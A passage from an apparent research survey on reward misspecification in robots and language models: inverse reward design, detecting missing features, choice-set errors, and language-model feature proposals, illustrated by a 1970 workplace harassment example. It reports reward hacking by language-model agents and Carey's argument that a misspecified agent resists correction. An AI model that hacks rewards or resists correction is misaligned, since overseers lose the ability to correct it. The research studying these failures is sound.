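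The agent selects questions by expected information, choosing those whose answers it can't predict now but could if it knew the true reward. This rules out questions that Alice would answer at random. Some questions offer a short list of rewards. Others fix most of the weights and let Alice set one or two, as if with a slider.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated Alice on flights with twenty features and on a grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five answers, even random questions that offered only a few rewards at a time led to better choices in new environments than the original method. The agent could also infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features when the questions asked only about plain weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a plain weighted sum too, it became confident but still chose badly.

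Questions of this kind adjust the weights on features the agent already has. Mindermann and colleagues note that if a feature is absent from the training environment, as lava was, their method can't infer its weight either. They suggest designing the environments as well as the questions.

### Several sources and several environments

A designer can cover more situations by writing more than one proxy. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes a "divide and conquer" extension, developed with Ellis Ratner, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment and the agent combines them. Each reward then has to work in only one environment, and a feature that never varies in one may vary in another.

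Combining sources of reward information is harder when they conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities from the two sources. If each source strongly favours a different reward, every candidate reward is very unlikely according to at least one of them, and the normalised result is mostly an artefact. At least one source must rest on a bad model of Alice, so the agent should become less certain.

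Multitask inverse reward design mixes behaviours instead of weights. The agent simulates what it would do under each of the two input rewards, mixes the resulting behaviours in random proportions, and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. An agent following any reward in the resulting posterior provably earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two input rewards.

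The guarantee has a drawback, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate with a cooking robot. Flour can become pasta, or it can become dough and then either cake or toast. One input gives cake 3 points and toast none, the other does the reverse, and both give pasta 1 point. Neither input would lead the robot to make pasta, so the method rules pasta out and the robot makes dough. But each input might be wrong about the dish it scores highest, in which case pasta would be best and the robot should have kept the flour. A variant that allows each weight to be wrong separately does keep the flour, but it is less decisive everywhere else.

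The same trade-off limits how much extra sources can help with omissions. If both inputs lead to the same amount of some feature, every reward in the main method's posterior also leads to that amount. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this problem for cases where the inputs agree on something undesirable. If two designers forgot the same thing, their agreement would make the agent more confident, even though it should learn nothing from it.

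In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent continues to ask questions during deployment. It stores the environments it meets and, once it has a batch, asks which of several rewards works best in each. It plans cautiously until the answers resolve its uncertainty about the reward. In the main test, new batches introduced features that had been zero in every earlier environment. The agent needed about 40 updates to choose as well as possible, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start.

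That is encouraging for unweighted features, though each "new" feature was already in the reward function. The figure of 40 also looks a little too good, because with six batches of ten updates each, performance reached its best before the last features had appeared. This may be because the agent was choosing from a fixed list of complete reward functions, so learning some of the weights could identify the right function and therefore the remaining weights. There is no such list of what people might want. The simulated person answering the questions also knew the true reward, and Liampas concedes that a real person does not.

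### Language models

Research on language models from 2025 and 2026 tends to cite inverse reward design as background but use other methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, accepts that every proxy is imperfect and adjusts how strongly a system selects for the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions inverse reward design in its survey of earlier attempts to handle flawed rewards.

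The abbreviation IRD now has a second meaning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses it for designing rewards by trial and error, often with a language model proposing the candidates. Inverse reward design assumes that a similar process has already taken place, but who judges the result can differ in an important way. Some iterative systems, such as Eureka, revise the reward according to a benchmark score. An agent that applied inverse reward design to the resulting reward would infer what the benchmark measures and miss anything the benchmark left out.

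*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a language model's reward from examples of good answers for a particular audience, using a deliberately small set of features that a practitioner picks. The reward is small enough for people to inspect, but it can't express a quality of the answers that those features miss, however many examples show it.

Language models have much knowledge that Alice's robot lacked. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models small text maps with no explanation of the symbols. The models correctly interpreted tiles marked L as lava, but they still moved into it. On a lava-crossing task with a maximum score of about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the best of four models averaged −6.5. In one run, GPT-5-mini moved up into a lava tile because it misjudged its position as below the gap. These are 2025 models,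 and their trouble was with locating the lava, but the result shows that a model can represent a danger and still fail to avoid it.

### A designer who already knows

Mindermann and colleagues spell out an assumption behind the original experiments, which is that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. Alice can't write it down, but she recognises good behaviour when she sees it. The formula relies on this in treating her satisfaction with the robot's training behaviour as evidence about the true reward.

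Suppose the scheduling agent of 1970 keeps detailed records and can consider rewards that penalise schedules in which women resign soon after it assigns them to particular supervisors. In a trial, one proxy reward leads to a schedule that scores 12 points for output, attendance and cost, with two such resignations, while another leads to a schedule that scores 9 points, with none. The manager sees nothing wrong with the first schedule and adopts the proxy that produced it.

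If the true reward subtracted 5 points for each of those resignations, the first schedule would be worth 2 and the second 9. With β = 1, a manager who knew this, even implicitly, would have adopted the first proxy about once in 1,100 times. If the resignations didn't matter, the chance would be 95%. An agent that began with even odds now gives the penalty a probability of about 0.1%. The agent makes this mistake even though the pattern was in the records and the right reward was in the hypothesis space, because it treats the manager's failure to notice the pattern as strong evidence that the resignations don't matter. A higher β would make it even more confident.

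Lava was new, so it did not have this effect. If the trial had taken place in an office where no supervisor harassed anyone, the agent's prior over the pattern's weight would have stayed the same, and a cautious agent might have avoided schedules that produced the pattern later. It would have been just as likely to avoid any other unfamiliar pattern, including harmless ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that a robot in Lavaland that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

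Their model allows for a designer who makes random mistakes, but they leave systematic mistakes to future work. The manager's mistake is systematic, so asking the manager again wouldn't help, though evidence from somebody else might. If the agent also inferred a reward from the women's decisions to leave, that reward would conflict with the manager's, and a method like Krasheninnikov and colleagues' would keep both possibilities open. But someone would first have to decide that the women's decisions count as evidence of what the agent should pursue.

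## Detecting that no available reward explains a person's behaviour

Even an agent that accepts the women's resignations as evidence can misread them. Suppose the rewards it considers depend only on output, attendance and pay. None of them explains why a woman would leave a well-paid job with convenient hours, but the agent can still rank them using Bayes' rule. The rule divides each reward's score by the total of all the scores, so the probabilities always add up to 1. The total would show how badly the whole set predicted the evidence, but dividing by it removes that information from the probabilities.

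A smaller case shows how misleading the result can be. A robot arm is carrying a cup and considers two hypotheses: the person wants the cup lower, or wants it further from a laptop. The person can push the arm down, push it away from the laptop, or twist it so that the cup is upright. They are worried about spills, so they twist. Each hypothesis gives its favoured push a cost of 0 and the other push a cost of 2. The twist costs 2 under the height hypothesis but only 1 under the laptop hypothesis, because it happens to move the cup slightly away from the laptop. The robot assumes that

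P(correction) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

with β = 3. As in inverse reward design, a high β here means a careful person. The chance of a twist is then 0.2% under the height hypothesis and 4.7% under the laptop hypothesis. From even odds, the robot becomes 95% sure that the person cares about the laptop, although that hypothesis gave the twist less than a 5% chance.

Statisticians have the same problem. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that an idealised Bayesian agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the scientist using the method is not. Comparing the probabilities of several models therefore can't reveal a fault they all share. Their remedy is model checking, which means simulating data from the fitted model and comparing it with the real data. When Gelman and his co-workers studied income and voting in America,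 their first model gave each state its own political leaning but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Without calculating the probability that any model was true, they plotted the survey data against the model's curves and saw that it fit poorly, because the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

### Confidence as part of the inference

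*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds a check of this kind into the inference. The robot infers β along with the weights, assigning a probability to every combination of the two. If the robot can represent what a person wants, the person's behaviour should look fairly consistent under some set of weights, and the estimate of β will be high. The estimate is low when the person cares about something else, because their behaviour then looks almost random under every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. They fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions.

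Take the cup again, but let a twist cost 2 under both hypotheses, and suppose β could equally well be 0, 1 or 3. The person twists the arm:

| β | Chance of a twist under either hypothesis | Probability of this β afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.107 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.002 | under 1% |

The two hypotheses remain equally likely, while the probability that β is 0 rises from a third to about 75%, and would reach 91% after a second twist. If the person had pushed the arm down instead, the probability of the height hypothesis would have risen to 83%, so the robot can still learn from corrections that its hypotheses can explain. In the earlier version, where a twist reduced the reward by only 1 under the laptop hypothesis, inferring β as well lowers the robot's final probability for that hypothesis from 95% to 59%.

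How the robot should respond depends on its task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask what they meant. A robot that receives only occasional corrections could ignore any it can't explain and carry on. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to a robot that shares control with its user and hands back control when none of the intentions it knows explains the user's input.

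### Tests on a robot arm

In Bobu and colleagues' first study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred a high β and the right weights from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β, as intended.

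But in the same study, the robot also failed to detect a missing feature and raised a false alarm. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The false alarm involved a feature the robot did have, which added up the cup's height along the whole path. The best path by that measure dropped to the table at once, but people asked to keep the cup close to the table naturally lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, though the robot identified the right weights from all twelve together.

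The full calculation is too slow to run while somebody is pushing on the arm. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how much of the push was wasted. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and then calculates

β = k / [2λ(|push|² − |smallest push|²)]

where k is the number of dimensions a push can have and λ is the assumed cost of effort. For instance, let k be 7, for an arm with seven joints, let λ be 1, and let the squared size of the push be 9. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 8.5, β is 7. If it has a squared size of 2, β is 0.5, and most of the person's effort went into something for which the robot has no feature. The robot then changes its weights much less.

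To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from twelve more people. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned equally from every push would have learned something false.

Another twelve people then corrected the robot while it was learning. It either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and for each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Everyone worked with a version that fixed β and a version that estimated it. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning. When it had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly.

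Participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate that version significantly higher on understanding them or on doing the task as they wanted. A robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the cup's height, but it also leaves the cup at the wrong angle.

A low β can also mean either that a reward is missing or that the model of how people act on their wishes is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish the two. Such models are nearly always wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

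### Disobedience as a warning sign

A robot that takes orders can look for missing features in another way. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that inferred a person's reward from the person's orders, then did whatever that reward favoured, even if the latest order was different. Each decision had 10 possible actions, and the true reward depended on 10 features. A robot that lacked some of these features obeyed less than one with the full list, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct list, but it still did better than one that followed every order.

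The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best. In an example from the paper, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action never beats both of the others. If its real advantage is a third feature, such as being the only action that avoids lava, a robot without that feature would override an order to take that action. Extra features make the robot more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order.

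Milli and colleagues designed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates the reward from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to the same action. The researchers had proved that a robot using the best-fitting weights, with a generous limit on their size, will follow a first order whenever any weights could justify it. Frequent disagreement between the estimates and the orders therefore suggests that features are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulation, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did not change it when none were.

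The test can pass a robot that lacks only a few features. With ten actions whose feature values are random, nine features are enough to make any action the best under some weights. A robot that lacks one of ten features would therefore find a justification for every order in the trial, and pass. With only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values could ever be best, so the robot would soon disagree with an order.

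Errors other than missing features can also make a robot disregard orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a single wrong sign. One action is really worth 2 − 52θ points and the alternative is worth 1, where θ is either 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The robot's reward function mistakenly gives the first action 2 + 52θ points. The robot therefore prefers that action for either value of θ, so nothing it learns from an order can change its choice. If θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. Carey argues that a system designed to handle some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when it has kinds it wasn't designed to handle.

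### Options the person did not have

A check for poor fit also misses cases where a reward explains the behaviour easily but is wrong. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice, and so misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

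The robot is wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. If the person does something the robot had thought impossible, the error is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. In the peanuts example, the robot had thought the person's choice was possible, so it has no such sign of its error.

They measured the resulting loss in four small grid worlds containing lava, with randomly drawn choice sets for the simulated person and the robot. The typical loss was zero, because the robot usually chose an equally good route despite its mistaken assumptions. Losses occurred mainly when the best route was one the robot wrongly assumed the person could have chosen. When the robot included all the person's real options but added some imaginary ones, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. When it also left out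 some real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person can choose between only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot believes shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers the person likes long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes the worst mistakes less likely.

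That advice could do harm in the workplace of 1970. A woman might stay in a job where her supervisor harasses her because she can't afford to be unemployed. If harassment lowers her reward by 5 points and unemployment lowers it by 10, then with only those two options and β = 1, she would stay about 99% of the time. She would stay even more reliably if harassment didn't lower her reward at all, so her staying is almost no evidence of whether she minds it.

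Now suppose the agent believes that she could also have moved to an equally good job without harassment, and that moving would have had no downside. If harassment made staying 5 points worse for her, the chance of her staying would be 0.7%. If it made no difference to her, the chance would be 50%. An agent that began with even odds on these two possibilities would become nearly 99% sure that she doesn't mind harassment after seeing her stay. Her behaviour would seem reasonable, so the agent would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

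### Features that people taught badly

A person can fail to convey something even when the robot has a feature for it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for such cases by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at distances of 29, 30 and 31 centimetres, the variance is 1, and they were probably paying attention to the distance. If the distances are 10, 28 and 45 centimetres, the variance is about 306. They may not care about the laptop, or keeping the cup level may have taken all their attention.

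Some features naturally vary more than others, so a variance means little by itself. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it, and record each group's variances. The robot uses Bayes' rule to find which set of neglected features best explains the variances in the real demonstrations, then asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on those features.

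In a simulated task with four relevant features, the first ten demonstrations neglected one or two of them. A few extra demonstrations aimed at the features the method picked generally improved the learned reward more than demonstrations aimed at random ones, and nearly as much as if the robot had known which features were neglected. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with twelve people and a physical robot, but there the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test detection.

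*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same three authors, uses this diagnosis to choose better questions. Its method sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. Mistakes in the sorting carry over into what the robot learns. For example, if the robot classes a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards what the demonstrations showed about that feature and starts from a worse position.

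Both papers assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features. Their methods can identify a feature that the robot weights wrongly because it was not taught well, but not a feature missing from the list. Even a listed feature may be filtered out as irrelevant. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a language model judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and Merker and colleagues instruct it to answer no when this is unclear. For example, a typical manager in 1970 would probably have said that a woman's choice of supervisor was not necessary for planning shifts.

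### Which records would show a misfit

Bobu and colleagues regard expressive hypothesis spaces as a fundamental difficulty for detection, because some hypothesis may always fit the person's behaviour. Suppose the robot with the cup also has the hypothesis that the person wants the handle turned towards them, which favours a twist. After one twist, the probability of this hypothesis rises from 33% to 71%. The probability that β is 0 stays at a third, rather than rising to 75% as before, and the robot never detects that the person is worried about spills. More varied evidence can help, since a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of it.

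If the scheduling agent had a separate weight for each pair of worker and supervisor, it could mistakenly explain any set of resignations as a series of personal dislikes, as Farley might have done before her group compared cases.

An agent can detect that no available reward explains people's behaviour only if somebody acts differently because of the missing consideration. The manager of 1970 does not act differently, so the evidence has to come from the women.

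Carmita Wood's request for a transfer is probably the best evidence of this kind. Moving to a similar job takes effort and brings no obvious gain in pay or hours, so a model built on those features would explain it poorly. Louisa's resignation might also look odd if housecleaning paid less than the delicatessen, but one odd choice by an eighteen-year-old is easy to dismiss as noise.

Other records come with explanations that hide the misfit. Connie Korbel's headaches would appear as illness, and the story the bartenders invented for her would appear as car trouble. The letter in Lou's file would seem to explain her leaving. Women who ignored the harassment or pretended it was not happening might leave no trace.

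A low β for one of these women would not help her much if the agent treated it as a reason to ignore her. Ignoring the input is sensible when somebody has nudged a robot arm by accident, but in the workplace it would repeat what the unemployment service did when it classed Wood's reasons as "personal". It would be better to collect the choices that the available rewards explain poorly and look for what they have in common.

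Gelman and Shalizi's kind of check could detect the problem if someone thought to group the records by supervisor. Suppose the fitted model predicts that 10% of women resign each year, but 8 of the 20 women under one supervisor resign in a year. If resignations were independent, the chance of 8 or more would be about 1 in 2,400, so the model is almost certainly missing something about that supervisor, though the check doesn't identify what.

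But this check works best when harassment is unusual. If women under every supervisor resigned at the same rate, a model fitted to the firm's records would predict 8 resignations out of 20, and the resignations would not stand out. A comparison with men might still reveal a difference, unless the model already had a separate resignation rate for women.

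## Adding missing features through teaching, questions and language models

A high resignation rate under one supervisor may be a sign that the scheduling agent's model lacks something, but the agent can't act on this until it has a feature to weight. Early work got that feature from the person who had noticed the problem, while more recent work often gets it from a language model.

### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

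When the robot with the cup can't explain a correction with any reward available to it, it can ask the person to teach it the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) do this with feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person only has to move the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, without naming or measuring the feature.

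A small neural network then learns to give each raw state s a value φ(s) between 0 and 1, using pairs of states from the traces:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

If the network gives an early state 0.8 and a later one 0.3, this probability is 62%, and training pushes it up. Training also pulls the starting states of all the traces towards the same value, and does the same for the end states. A trace of 39 states, about the average in one of the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten such traces provide 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 ties between starts and ends.

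The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero and goes back to the correction it could not explain:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 on the robot's planned path and 2 on the corrected path. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on closeness falls from 0 to −2, and the robot plans a new path that avoids the laptop.

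Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a physical robot arm, using traces from an expert. They checked the results on 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The hardest, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

The raw state combined the positions of joints and objects with the rotation of the robot's hand. Training on both together was difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations, so the researchers gave it only positions or only rotations. Someone therefore had to know whether the feature depended on positions or rotations.

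The researchers also compared traces with full demonstrations in three tasks where the robot knew two features and lacked a third. One robot learned the missing feature from traces. The other learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations, using the raw state and the two known features. The robot that learned from traces had a reward closer to the true one, however much data the two received, up to ten traces or demonstrations.

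Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. In a later extension by Bobu and colleagues, people taught every feature from scratch, and the results with novice teachers were less clear.

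The method assumes that people know what they are correcting, but not that they have a word for it. In 1970, Connie Korbel could have ranked her shifts from those she dreaded to those she didn't mind without the term "sexual harassment". From enough rankings like hers, an agent with detailed records might learn a function whose value is high when a particular man is in charge. A latent consideration would then have its own feature, even though nobody could name it.

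But she might also dread late finishes or long journeys home, and she couldn't change one thing while keeping the others the same, as someone moving a robot arm often can. The agent would also have to ask her the question, not the manager.

### Doing without a list of features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains neural networks to map raw states directly to rewards. For each path a person demonstrates, the robot generates slightly distorted copies and trains the networks to score the original above them. It also trains them to score a correction above the stretch of path it replaced and, when a person ranks two paths, to score the preferred path above the other.

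They compared this with feature traces on three tasks, using simulated people and a real arm. Each task depended on two features, the distance to the goal and one other, such as height above the table. Each robot received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the robot that used feature traces also received ten traces for every feature it lacked. When both features were available from the start, the method without features did no better than feature traces. When one or both were missing, it came closer to the ideal path on every task.

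This result and the seemingly opposite one from Bobu and colleagues may both be right, since the two studies used different raw-state methods and different tests. Mehta and Losey measured how well the robot performed the task it had just learned, while Bobu and colleagues measured the reward across the arm's whole reach and on 100 random paths. A network trained on a few paths can be good near those paths and poor elsewhere.

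In Mehta and Losey's user study, fifteen people taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The arm generally did better with Mehta and Losey's method than with three others that also use no features, but the study did not include a method that uses features.

When a network learns the reward from raw states, nobody has to notice that a feature is missing. But if none of the paths people show it goes near lava, its score for lava will be more or less arbitrary.

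### Asking about neglected features

Teaching takes effort, and a person who neglected a feature once may do so again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. Standard methods choose the question whose answer should be most informative, given what the robot learned from earlier demonstrations. If the robot learned the wrong thing from those demonstrations, it uses its first questions to correct the error.

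Their robot therefore edits its beliefs before it asks anything. It begins with its sorting of features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The table shows the edit with invented weights, where a positive weight means keeping a distance:

| Distance to | Weight after demonstrations | Sorted as | Weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
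| Person | −0.2 ± 0.1 | Neglected | No value favoured |
| Apple | 0.3 ± 0.1 | Irrelevant | 0 ± 0.1 |

If the person really wants a weight of 0.5 on distance from themselves, that value is seven standard deviations from the robot's estimate after the demonstrations. After the edit, nearly all the robot's uncertainty is about that one weight, so the most informative questions offer paths that differ in how close they come to the person. A language model classifies each feature ten times, and the more often it outputs "irrelevant", the more firmly the robot holds that feature's weight near zero.

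Merker and colleagues simulated two table-top scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractions, and tried neglecting each relevant feature and each pair of them. Averaged over all 20 cases, the edited beliefs gave 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at that person.

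The robot can also say which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In simulation, this helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance later declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task, with and without each of the two changes. The edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them overall, and one liked balancing the features without guidance. The study gave the robot the correct sorting of features and told participants the four objectives, so it tested the questions but not the diagnosis.

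The questions cover only features already on the robot's list, and they could hide a missing feature. When the robot asks a person to attend only to the laptop, it interprets the answer as if nothing else affected it. A person worried about something off the list would either set that worry aside, as asked, or give an answer that the robot would attribute to the laptop.

Asking people for their reasons can create a similar problem. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines people's choices with their statements about which features mattered. If someone picks a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method can infer that they may not care about its weight. This inference is often fair. But if a woman in 1970 explained her resignation in the terms she had, the method would treat her silence about harassment as a sign that it didn't matter to her.

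### Features that language models propose

A language model can suggest a feature that neither the designer nor the user has listed. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4o two paths, one that a person demonstrated and one that scores highest under the robot's current reward. They prompt it for one new feature that explains the difference, then for code that measures that feature. The robot fits weights for the enlarged list of features by inverse reinforcement learning. If its new path still differs too much from the person's, it queries GPT-4o for another feature.

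The researchers compared this with asking for features on the basis of the task description alone, and with learning from raw states. They scored each robot's path from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best, after moving the goal:

| Missing feature | Two paths compared | Task description only | Raw states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
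| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

A random path scored 0.62 in the lava maze and just under 0.4 on the arm tasks. The proposals for lava were evidently right, and those for the other features were at least useful. When the model had no demonstration to explain, it tended to propose many irrelevant features. For a physical four-legged robot in a cluttered room, for example, it included the robot's position relative to every object.

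The prompts made the problem easier than it would be for a designer who had forgotten something. In the mazes, the model received the type and position of every object, and the instructions asked for a distance to something visible, so lava was one of only a few possible answers. For the arm, the prompt mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip, and gave the positions of the laptop and the person. The simulations also used the true features to decide when the robot could stop looking. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method works only where the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

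It also needs a demonstration that differs from what the robot would have done, which the manager of 1970 would probably not have given.

### Features extracted from people's choices

Language-model developers collect large sets of human choices between pairs of responses, and these choices may reflect considerations that no one listed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for such considerations without starting from a hypothesis. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then finds recurring differences. It uses 32 components per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at pairs where a component is strongly active and describes what they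 have in common.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. In predicting people's choices, the components alone achieved about 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, but the method never used those explanations. As judged by a language model, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active component, compared with 33.3% when the components were picked at random from the inactive ones.

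The method showed that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often when the other answer was harmful. A refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 clearest examples raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier way of turning such data into written principles, missed this preference and found fewer significant preferences overall.

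A correct description can still mislead. In another dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was more likely because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions than because people didn't care about the environment. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability anyway, even for questions where it did matter.

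The method can find a feature only if the two responses in a pair can differ in it. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the choices can't show which people prefer. Movva and colleagues suggest checking for this before paying anyone to choose, but the check can reveal a lack of variation only in features that someone thinks to look for.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to generate features. For pairs of options, the model writes reasons for choosing each one, groups the reasons into themes, and turns the main themes into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. The method then scores the options on each dimension and learns a person's weights from their choices. It can also show people what it has inferred from each choice and let them change it.

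In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation between options, while the ten dimensions that cover the most would have covered roughly 26% to 31%. Yet the named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as those ten, so much of the variation they left out may not have mattered to people. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not check the named dimensions against an independent list, so it is unclear whether any important ones were missing.

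People's approval was also an unreliable check. When participants could accept or reject the inferences about their taste in films, they preferred the resulting summaries, but those summaries predicted their choices no better. Participants could reject or adjust a dimension but not add one.

### What a language model can find in text

Even so, language models can suggest far more considerations than any designer would list. If Alice had described a volcanic area to a model, its answer would probably have included lava. A model asked today what a shift-scheduling system might overlook would very likely mention harassment, because people have been writing about it for half a century. A great many omissions involve problems that somebody has already described but the designer didn't think of.

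These methods are more likely to miss knowledge held by a small group, even if it is written down. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method keeps the main themes and drops the rest, and Merker and colleagues ask their model what a typical person would consider necessary. A typical white Briton in the 1950s would not have described the situation of Caribbean immigrants' children the way those children did. A designer can ask a model for minority views, but must first know that there are some worth asking for.

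The evidence is even weaker for an unarticulated consideration. The models' training text already covered lava, laptops and privacy, so these experiments don't show whether a model could form a concept that its text lacked. Writing from before 1970 would have included accounts of unwanted advances, spiteful bosses and women who left good jobs, and a model trained only on that writing might be able to connect them, as Farley's class did. But the class worked from its members' own experience, while Wojtowicz and colleagues' model generates its own reasons, and in 1970 those would probably have been the reasons people already accepted.

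Movva and colleagues' approach looks more promising here, because it finds a pattern before anyone describes it. A similar network, given the employer's records instead of chatbot responses, might pick out a group of resignations with something in common. But the researchers then test each description by having a second language model use it to judge new examples, and they discard any component whose description doesn't predict where it is active. A pattern that the available vocabulary can't describe would probably fail that test. To catch it, someone would have to keep the rejected patterns and read the cases behind each one side by side.

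## Hypothesis spaces that can grow

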